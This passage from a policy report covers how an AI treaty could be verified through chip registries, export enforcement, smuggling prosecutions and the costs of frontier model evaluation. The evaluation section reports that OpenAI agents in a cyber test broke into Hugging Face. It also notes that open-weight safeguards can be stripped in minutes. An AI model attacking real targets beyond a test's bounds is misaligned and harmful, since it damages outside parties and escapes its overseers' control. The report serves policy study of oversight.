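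The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets inconsistent deadlines for listing a country's chips. The treaty text gives each member 120 days to list every covered cluster. The timetable in an appendix starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and reaches those of 1,000 by day 10, those of 100 by day 100, and those of 16 only in the second year. A member that followed this timetable would breach the treaty. The commentary considers staged deadlines, which would solve the problem but give owners more time to hide their chips.

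The census matters because later bookkeeping can reveal only changes from the opening figure. If a company leaves 500 chips out of its first declaration, every later balance will still add up. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes detect a false opening figure from physical traces. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Chips leave no such traces, so the authority has to rely on sales records and informants.

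### Balancing the books

Nuclear material accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. For each part of a facility, and for a set period, the operator takes the opening stock, adds receipts, and subtracts shipments and known losses. The result is the amount that ought to be there. Staff then measure what is there. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses) − physical count

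In a plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, the amount on record rarely matches the amount measured, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks in pipes. In a plant that separates plutonium, a difference of one percent could be ordinary measurement error. Inspectors check whether the difference is larger than such errors can explain, and compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. A power reactor is simpler, because its fuel comes in sealed, numbered assemblies that staff can count. The count should match the records exactly, and any difference means that somebody has made a mistake or that fuel is missing. Chips can also be counted one by one, so their count should match the records too.

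Suppose a state has the following year:

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4,000 |
| Imported | + 1,200 |
| Re-exported | − 300 |
| Scrapped | − 150 |
| On the books | 4,750 |
| Counted by inspectors | 4,690 |
| Missing | 60 |

The missing 60 chips are 1.3 percent of the stock, but they matter because they are nearly four times the threshold of 16. If someone has connected them in one room, they form an undeclared covered cluster. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency, that cluster could complete a training run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, in two days, and a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six and a half months. If four buyers have 15 each, none of the chips has to be in a declared facility, although the seller should have reported the sales. *A Narrow Path* sets its threshold at about 100 H100s, so 60 missing chips would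 not form a covered cluster under its rules.

An error in the paperwork may explain the gap. If the exporting country recorded 1,140 chips shipped instead of 1,200, the importer's figure was wrong, and the corrected book total is 4,690. Destruction certificates for 210 chips instead of 150 would also lower the total to 4,690. Serial numbers are more informative than totals because they identify the missing chips and where each was last recorded. They also show when unlisted chips have offset missing ones. If 200 listed chips were absent and 140 unlisted ones had appeared, the total would still be short by only 60.

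If the paperwork does not explain the gap, the verification body can follow the increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence that Baker and colleagues suggest. It first asks for clarification, then concentrates its inspections and interviews on the suspect site, and then requests more intrusive access than usual. It can also impose partial penalties. In extreme cases it could demand that the state switch off its declared clusters, but that would not affect 60 chips located elsewhere. For a gap of this size, the verification body should treat the missing chips as a possible hidden cluster until someone finds them, without yet accusing the state of cheating.

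The more chips are missing, the sooner the body has to act. By the same assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, so 60 chips would need 195 days and 130 chips would need 90. A physical count every 90 days would therefore reveal a missing cluster of up to about 130 chips before it could finish a prohibited run. An annual count would be soon enough only for clusters of up to about 32 chips. Regular counts would be too slow for 1,000 missing chips, which would need only 12 days.

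Inspectors could keep the work manageable by counting a sample. If 60 of 4,750 listed chips are missing, a random sample of 100 has a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 235 has a 95 percent chance. Inspectors would have to check about 770 chips for a 95 percent chance of detecting that 17 are missing, the fewest that could form a covered cluster. These figures treat each H100-equivalent as one chip. A sample would often miss smaller losses, and the authority should carry forward those it does find, because ten chips missing this year and ten more next year are together enough for a covered cluster.

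Chips are easier to count than plutonium but harder to find once lost. Scher and Thiergart point out that they are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. The significant quantity of chips is also less stable. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, 60 chips could do next year what takes 180 today.

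### Chips that someone abroad is using

Nuclear material is also only useful to whoever has it, whereas a developer can rent a thousand chips in another country and use them over the internet. The host country's registry would be accurate and the developer's own country would have nothing to register, but neither country's records would show who was training a model. The MIRI draft lets non-members keep renting chips in member states and relies on monitoring the chips themselves, though Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

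Cloud providers can supply some of the missing information by checking their customers, as banks do. A provider would confirm who the customer is, find out who ultimately owns it, and add up what it rents across all its accounts. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two ask providers of computing power to check their customers.

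The United States has made such checks a legal duty for some providers. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s and adds that data centres must look into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

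An agreement could copy the method, but the American threshold suits a different purpose. It is 47 times the one in the MIRI draft, and 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers might not be covered. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, but an agreement on training would have to cover customers from every country, including the members' own.

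Even a thorough customer check identifies who is renting the chips but not what they run on them. A customer may resell its access, and a respectable company could carry out a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart describe a further step, in which a data centre records the jobs its chips have run, lets inspectors verify the record, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. This record is separate from the compute registry and would be much harder to verify. Customer checks are still worth having, because inspectors can use them to identify which few of a provider's clients rent enough computing power to matter.

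### Reporting schemes in 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of AI chips anywhere. Since then governments have introduced or proposed reporting duties that cover parts of this tracking. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the US government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The rule that replaced it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. The US government may therefore know more about the chips in some Malaysian data centres than the Malaysian government does.

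Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the government carries this out, the import disclosures will supply the receipts side of the balance. The power data will allow a rough check on it, since chips that run continuously draw a predictable amount of power. As reported, the plan does not mention re-exports, scrapping or inspectors' counts, which the government would need to work out how many chips should be in the country.

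The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That text would let the Commerce Department choose among permitted means, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The same objection applies to any registry that relies on scheduled counts. An amendment text from June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would also let the department require reports when a chip's security mechanism fails to give the expected confirmation. In early December, congressional leaders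 agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which still has to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Act covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so the United States, which has the most AI chips, would still have no count of its own.

### Staff, law and software for a small state

A state with a few data centres would need a small office. The estimate below assumes a time for each duty in the MIRI draft and does not describe an existing agency. It also assumes that the state has the 4,750 H100-equivalents of the worked example, spread over five data centres, and that each employee works 200 days a year.

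| Task | Assumption | Days of work a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking register updates | 5 sites, 4 updates each, 2 days per update | 40 |
| Counting chips on site | 20 visits, 2 people, 3 days including travel and the report | 120 |
| Transfers, repairs and scrapping | 100 reports at half a day each; 2 officials attend 20 of them for a day | 90 |
| Reviewing data centres' customer checks | 5 operators, 10 days each | 50 |
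| Looking for undeclared clusters | 2 full-time investigators | 400 |
| Director, lawyer, database and security specialist | 3 full-time posts | 600 |
| Total | | 1,300 |

That comes to six and a half posts. If the first four tasks took three times as long, the total would rise to nine and a half. An office of seven to ten people is therefore a reasonable guess, though it would need close to ten to open a suspected site within 24 hours at any time of year. Counting chips is a small part of the work. Twenty visits a year would allow a sample of 235 chips every quarter, or 47 per site.

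Most of the staff time is fixed. The investigators and the three permanent posts account for 1,000 of the 1,300 days, and a state with one data centre would need them almost as much as a state with ten. The assumption about investigators is the least certain. Two investigators could follow up mismatches in sales records in a small country, but not in one with an active trade in smuggled chips.

The software is the easiest part. A list of 4,750 chips would fit in a spreadsheet. The authority would need an ordinary database on a secure server, a log of every change and who made it, and a file format shared with other members so that they can match an exporter's entry with an importer's.

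The law would take longer. It would have to give officials and inspectors the right of entry, require owners, sellers and repairers to report, and give the authority access to customs and electricity records. It would also have to bind foreign companies that operate in the country, set penalties, and punish officials who leak commercial data. Legislatures seldom pass such laws quickly. The United States took 18 months after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention to pass its implementing act. A member of the MIRI agreement would have 120 days to submit its first register, so in practice a country would have to pass the law before joining.

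## Policing the export and transit of AI chips

A national authority that keeps accounts of AI chips depends on customs officers to record imports and re-exports. If chips leave the country unrecorded, the authority will find them missing at the next count but won't know where they went. Scher and Thiergart therefore make preventing smuggling a condition for any chip count that relies on inspections. Treaty drafters have given smuggling less attention than the chip registry. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three include export controls on AI chips and only two include ways of detecting illegal trade.

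Export enforcement is a state's work to keep controlled goods from buyers who are not allowed to have them. In an AI agreement, it would stop members' chips from reaching outsiders or moving from declared sites to hidden ones within member states. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if it worked, members would need to search each state for hidden clusters only once, when it joins. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep computing power in fewer places, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Good enforcement by exporters would therefore reduce what many other states need before they can join.

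### The parts of export enforcement

Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells thirty AI servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur. Before anyone can police the sale, the servers have to be on a control list, the legal list of goods that need permission to cross a border. The American list defines AI chips by their performance. Another state could copy it quickly, but would still need a law that makes the list binding and someone who can tell whether a particular server falls under it. Customs tariff codes don't help much, because they put AI servers in the same classes as other computers.

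Next, the exporter applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. An official approves the sale, refuses it, or attaches conditions such as a ban on resale. Even a licence granted too easily leaves a record that investigators can use later. Customs officers then compare shipments with what the licences allow.

Physical searches catch few smuggled AI chips, and three H100 servers are enough for a covered cluster under the MIRI draft. Singapore's port handled about 41 million standard containers in 2024. If customs opened 2 percent of them at random, a smuggler who sent three servers in each of ten containers would have an 82 percent chance of getting all ten through. On a scanner, an officer would see racks of electronics, as he would expect from paperwork for ordinary servers. Officers do better when they have a reason to pick a shipment, such as a tip or evidence that a new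 company has bought more hardware than its building could power.

End-user checks are meant to establish whether the buyer is real and keeps the chips. Under the US rule of November 2026, exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its own customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Installed chips can need a new authorisation if the data centre later serves a restricted company, so the checks continue after delivery.

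When a check fails, investigators have to trace payments and company ownership, often with help from police abroad. The state then penalises offenders through the courts or by cutting off their supply. The US Commerce Department cuts off supply through its Entity List of foreign companies, which may receive American goods only under a licence that the department usually refuses.

### Why a state with few chips needs them

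A state that owns hardly any AI chips may still have thousands of them pass through its airport. Nuclear trade has long had a similar problem. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan ran a network that had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped to Libya through Dubai, although neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had a nuclear weapons programme. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship carrying such parts diverted to Italy and seized the parts there. The Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010.

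Dubai was useful partly because of its free zones, where companies can unload, repack and re-export goods duty-free, often with lighter checks. A shipment can enter addressed to one company and leave addressed to another. The exporting country sees a lawful sale to the first company, and the final buyer's country may see nothing.

A transit state needs every part of enforcement, because the other parts cannot make up for a missing one. Without a list that covers the goods, customs has no ground for holding a suspicious crate. Without licences or notices, officers learn of a shipment only when it arrives. Without investigators, a smuggler whose shipment is seized loses only that load and can register the company again under a new name. Each part can be small, however. A port that handles twenty chip shipments a year needs one or two people who understand them, and they could share an office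 with the staff of the compute registry.

### How many chips go astray

Nobody has an exact count of smuggled chips, and the available estimates measure different things. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is largely scattered reports of deals. Scher and colleagues' range of 100,000 to a million H100s is a total rather than a yearly figure. Epoch AI's figure of more than $3 billion through Malaysia comes from trade data, which can show a suspicious flow but not the contents of the shipments. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, that sum would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, or fewer if it includes the rest of the servers.

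A different approach starts from the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Most were probably bought lawfully by companies that do not publish what they own, so the 4.5 million is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, not an estimate of smuggling.

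Even the low end of these ranges would be a problem for an agreement. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency, 10,000 H100s in one network would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. The median of 140,000 would reach 10²⁷, the highest limit among the proposals already described, in about twelve weeks. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, so a government that wanted to break the agreement would first have to gather them. But if these estimates are roughly right, enough chips were diverted in one year under the 2024 controls to exceed any of the proposed limits.

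### Prosecutions and blacklists

The smuggling methods described in American prosecutions are ordinary. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with sending about 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They had allegedly bought the chips through a Florida company whose name suggested a real-estate business. A month later the department announced a Texas case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, in which a Houston company had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said warehouse workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

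Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. Ministers said the servers had gone on to Malaysia. The charge was fraud because Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, as its government told parliament that month. Prosecutors could therefore act against an exporter who lied to a supplier, but one who told the truth about an unlisted chip might have broken no Singaporean law.

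The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that spun off from a Chinese gaming firm. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. If all of that money had been spent on chips, it would have bought about 148,000 H100s. The figure covers all the reported imports, and nobody has proved in court that any of the hardware was diverted.

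US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American and Singaporean officials jointly visited the company in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting. The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related or neighbouring firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, some 17 months after that visit. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Both countries' investigations were still open that week, according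 to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

Part of the delay seems to have been political. Citing unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that President Trump had approved action three times and that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had held it up. A department spokesperson denied that another minister had confronted Lutnick about it but did not immediately comment on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. The pause itself is public record. Before the Megaspeed listing, Washington had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

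### What transit states changed

Malaysia widened its 2010 law in July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of American origin needed a permit. The ministry also reminded companies that they must already give 30 days' notice before moving goods not on any control list if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that a buyer will misuse them. The permits gave officials something new to check. But the duty to notify depends on exporters reporting their own suspicions, which smugglers will not do.

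The permits were demanding for a ministry that had dealt mainly with weapons-related goods. Officials have to recognise a restricted chip inside a server, investigate a buyer that may be only a few months old, and decide while the seller waits. Customs has to find the shipments for which nobody applied. Because the rule covers American chips, Malaysian officials also have to follow changes in American definitions. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice of every transfer, whatever the exporter suspected. That is easier to enforce, because failing to give notice is itself an offence.

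The United States vets Gulf buyers before the chips leave. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The rule of November 2026 goes further and requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless only pre-approved entities are involved, according to Holland & Knight. Because the exporter's government chooses the buyers, the host government has less to do but also gets less practice in judging them.

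The same rule comes close to making export enforcement an entry requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The licence covers transfers within these countries as well as shipments to them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a Malaysian data centre that resells its chips to a neighbour can need American permission. Officials deciding on an application are to consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well the country works with American enforcers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The department also plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures including import restrictions.

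A state that improved its enforcement would thus get chips more easily, which is the incentive Belfield wants from his chip-trading pact. However, the US government alone judges that enforcement, and it has commercial interests of its own. Its commerce secretary can designate further countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Under a multilateral agreement, members would presumably want the verification body to judge enforcement, using criteria published in advance.

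### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the day before Washington released that rule, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the full text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories state a "common understanding" that it is essential to economic security to protect both critical infrastructure, including ports and logistics networks, and sensitive technologies whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would cause serious harm. They call this protection "a shared endeavor". VOA (2026) summarised the declaration as a pledge to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies, but the text is looser than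 that and does not mention smuggling by name.

None of this adds a duty that another signatory could check. The declaration contains no common control list or binding export limits, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes. The signatories reaffirm cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so Singapore could sign without changing its position on other countries' controls. Five proposed working groups would do the practical work, including one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". Delegates discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). A shared list of AI chips, or a common form for reporting re-exports, would be a sensible first product and need no treaty.

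Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. They do not seem to have signed by early December, when Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten signatories. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica itself in June by signing a separate declaration, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Some EU governments worry that Washington's proposed rules are too broad, and China objects to exclusive groupings of this kind.

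Signing the declaration did not bring any country lighter export controls. The United States imposed new licence requirements on Singapore and the United Arab Emirates the day after they signed. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil face the same requirement as Singapore but are not signatories, so the declaration leaves out several of the places where its members most need cooperation on diversion.

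### Resolution 1540 and the universal duty

Every state already has a duty to police exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The UN Security Council imposed it through Resolution 1540 in April 2004, six months after the seizure of the Libyan shipment. No state had to accede, because the Council used its power under the UN Charter to bind all members. Governments must keep these weapons and related materials from terrorists and other non-state actors. Their measures must include border controls, controls on export, transit, transhipment and re-export, checks on end users, and penalties.

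The Council attached no list of goods and only called on states to draw up their own. It required controls to be "appropriate" and "effective" without defining either word. States had six months to report what they had done. A committee of the Council, with help from a small group of experts, enters each state's laws and enforcement measures in a matrix, a table with a row for each obligation and columns for each type of weapon. The experts also use official public sources and invite the government to correct their entries. The committee rightly presents the matrix as a reference tool and not as a verdict on compliance, because it shows whether a country has a law on transhipment but not whether port officials have ever applied it.

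Poor states can ask for help through the same committee. A government describes what it lacks, such as a draft law or training for customs officers, and the committee circulates the request to states and organisations that have offered assistance. The committee does not run projects itself, and no donor has to respond, so a country of little interest to donors can wait a long time. In December 2016 the Council was still calling for better matching of offers and requests.

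Twelve years after the deadline, 17 of the UN's 193 members had still not submitted a first report, according to the committee's 2016 review. Most were African, and several were among the poorest countries in the world. The number has since fallen below ten. North Korea is among them, though its reasons differ from those of small states. Small foreign ministries usually fail to report because the work takes lawyers and customs officials weeks, the report concerns materials their countries do not have, and there is little consequence for being late. Caribbean governments had the same difficulty, and from 2009 a regional coordinator worked on behalf of several small states there.

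Filing a report is also easier than setting up controls. The Emirates and Malaysia, both far richer than the states that did not report, took three and six years after the resolution to pass their export-control laws. A similar duty for AI chips would probably produce reports within a few years and working controls much later, if at all. Its clear advantage over a treaty is that it would give every customs service a legal reason to stop a suspicious crate, even in countries that never joined the AI agreement. The United States, China and Russia would each have to refrain from vetoing it in the Security Council.

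### Is it the hardest capacity to build?

Export enforcement may be harder to build than chip counting or model testing, because it depends more on honest officials than on technology. The value of the chips could tempt those officials. Three H100 servers contain about $744,000 worth of chips, many times what a customs officer earns in a year in most transit countries. An officer who lets a crate through may also leave no trace for a later inspector to find, unlike someone who makes a false entry in a registry.

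The published cases only partly support the idea. In Florida, Texas and Singapore, prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived suppliers or disguised the goods, and bribed customs officers are not central to any of these cases. That is weak evidence against bribery, since a successful bribe keeps a case from coming to light. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, investigators had done their work on Megaspeed, but a minister worried about trade held up its listing. An agreement would need enforcement offices that can withstand pressure from ministers and big importers, which officials' personal honesty does not guarantee.

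Technology cannot make up for a government that does not want to enforce its controls, but it can reduce the number of officials who have to be trustworthy. If a factory reports each chip's serial number when it ships and an inspector confirms the number at the destination, comparing the two records will expose a crate that disappeared on the way, even if every officer at the transit port took a bribe. Chips that report their own location would add another check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking from factory to data centre enough to stop uncontrolled acquisition today. But they assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, where most of the difficulty lies.

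Once a mismatch appears, someone has to find the chips. Outsiders can lend staff and software for this, as they can for the chip count, but they cannot lend legal powers. Arresting a company director or opening bank records takes police, prosecutors and courts that already function. Testing frontier models takes rarer skills, but far fewer states need them. Export enforcement is therefore probably the hardest capacity for a transit hub to build from nothing, but a fairly light burden for a country with little trade in electronics.

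As with chip counting, a demanding entry test would do harm. If the agreement excluded Malaysia until its courts had convicted enough smugglers, other members would lose the customs data they need to trace shipments. Two entry conditions seem reasonable: a law that lets officers stop and hold a shipment of AI chips, and a duty to share the records of such shipments with the exporting state and the verification body. Convictions can come later, and the verification body can withhold approval of new shipments if none follow.

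A poor transit state could make enforcement easier by restricting the chip trade to one port and one airport. The convention on trade in endangered species already lets members name the ports where such goods must clear customs. A handful of trained officers would then cover all the lawful chip traffic, and they would need no further proof that a server found leaving the country anywhere else was illegal. The United States is backing a similar $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, though Bureaucracy Times reports open questions about how the government will pay for it and monitor it.

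## What it takes to evaluate frontier models

Chip counts and customs records show how much computing power a state controls, but not what the models trained on it can do. Frontier evaluation means testing a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. Testers might ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, whether it deceives its users, and how easily they can get round its refusals.

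How much evaluation an agreement needs depends on what it limits. The MIRI draft limits the computation used in training, so inspectors need a count of operations and hardly need to test the finished model. Belfield's agency would share and standardise the results of safety tests. An agreement that banned the release of models above some level of ability would depend entirely on tests, because only a test can show whether a model is above that level.

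### The inputs to a test

To test whether a model can attack a computer network without human help, a government's engineers first build a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. One range that the UK's AI Security Institute used in 2026 takes an attacker through 32 steps, from looking around a company's network to controlling all of it. The engineers then connect the model to hacking tools through software called a scaffold, set a limit on time or money, and run the attack several times.

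The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to spend more on model evaluation, points out that scores depend increasingly on the scaffold, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to find a model's highest ability. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it reached the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

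Testers need access to a version of the model without its safeguards, preferably before release, because an ordinary customer cannot tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request is able to fulfil it. The AI Security Institute gets early access by working closely with the companies. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from developers and penalise them. Even a government with frontier developers on its territory may have to wait for access. According to IFP, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still could not use Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it. A small state with no developer has less bargaining power to get access.

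A state can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of two eight-chip H100 servers, which are too few chips for the MIRI draft to require registration. A government learns little from testing an open-weight model's safeguards, because users can remove them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK institute that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

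**Computing and model use.** For closed models, the cost of computing is mostly what the developer charges to use the model. In September 2026, Epoch AI ran models on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as part of its FrontierMath tests. It capped each attempt at $300 or 72 hours and still spent more than $220,000 in total, enough for over 700 attempts at the full $300. Attempts on cyber ranges cost about as much. The UK institute has let models use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in one attack. At an assumed average of $1 to $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses all of them costs $100 to $500.

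A model that fails a task with a $300 spending limit might succeed with $3,000, so a failure shows only that the model could not do the task on that budget with that scaffold. A government planning for a well-funded attacker needs tests with larger budgets than a government worried about amateurs does.

**Engineers and specialists.** IFP estimates that one technical employee on a salary of $195,200 costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Specialists in biology and weapons are harder to find than engineers, but an institute can borrow them. IFP expects the American centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments that already employ such people. The EU buys some of this help. In July 2025 its AI Office opened a €9 million tender for outside technical support, and one of the tender's six parts covers chemical, biological, radiological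 and nuclear threats, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

**Human comparison groups.** A test score means little until testers know how people do on the same task. METR, an American research group, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. In January 2026 it reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. If three people each spent 16 hours on one task at $150 an hour, timing it would cost $7,200, and timing all 26 would cost about $187,000. METR can afford that, but recruiting 78 people with the right skills who will spend two days on a test is harder, and the tasks get longer as models improve.

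Comparisons are costlier still in biology, where testers want to know whether a model makes novices more capable than an internet search does. They give one group the model and the other only the internet, then count how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task. The number of people each group needs is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

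where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and p̄ is their average. The constants allow a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and give an 80 percent chance of noticing a real effect. If the model raises success from 10 to 40 percent, 32 people in each group are enough. If it raises success from 10 to 20 percent, which would still double the number of capable novices, the trial needs about 200 in each. At 40 hours each and $50 an hour, pay alone comes to $128,000 for the small trial and $800,000 for the large one. A cheap trial can therefore miss an effect that matters.

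**Secure facilities.** A model being tested for hacking ability may attack real targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers need networks with no outside connection and staff who watch the runs. They also have to keep the test questions secret, because good questions about making pathogens would be useful to people trying to make them, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

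### What governments spend

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of over £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it a further £120 million in October.

The UK institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a yearly allocation about one-eighth the size of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. The administration has since renamed the center the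 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For 2027, the administration requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million for all the work the government has assigned to it, including work on standards and foreign AI. Using IFP's ratios for overheads, contracts and computing, those sums would pay for roughly 57 and 185 posts. IFP wants a bigger centre, so its higher figure is partly an argument for more funding. Still, the UK institute already spends about as much as IFP proposes for a much richer country.

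The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two units that do most of the work of enforcing the AI Act employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A July 2026 recruitment call sought specialists to build and run tests and also to investigate companies for breaking the law (EU Careers, 2026). The office has struggled to find such people, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported, and two rounds of hiring brought in 27 technology specialists. A ministry in a small country that pays less will have more trouble recruiting than the EU.

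Most smaller institutes are attached to existing organisations. Singapore's grew out of a university centre for digital trust, for which the government had set aside S$50 million in 2022. Japan placed its institute inside a government information-technology agency in 2024, and South Korea opened one the same year inside a state electronics laboratory. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. India chose a network of universities and research bodies instead of a single laboratory. Kenya joined the international network of institutes in 2024 without having its own institute. None of these arrangements has nearly as much money or staff as the British institute, and a country with Kenya's income would struggle to match even Canada's budget.

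### Three levels of capacity

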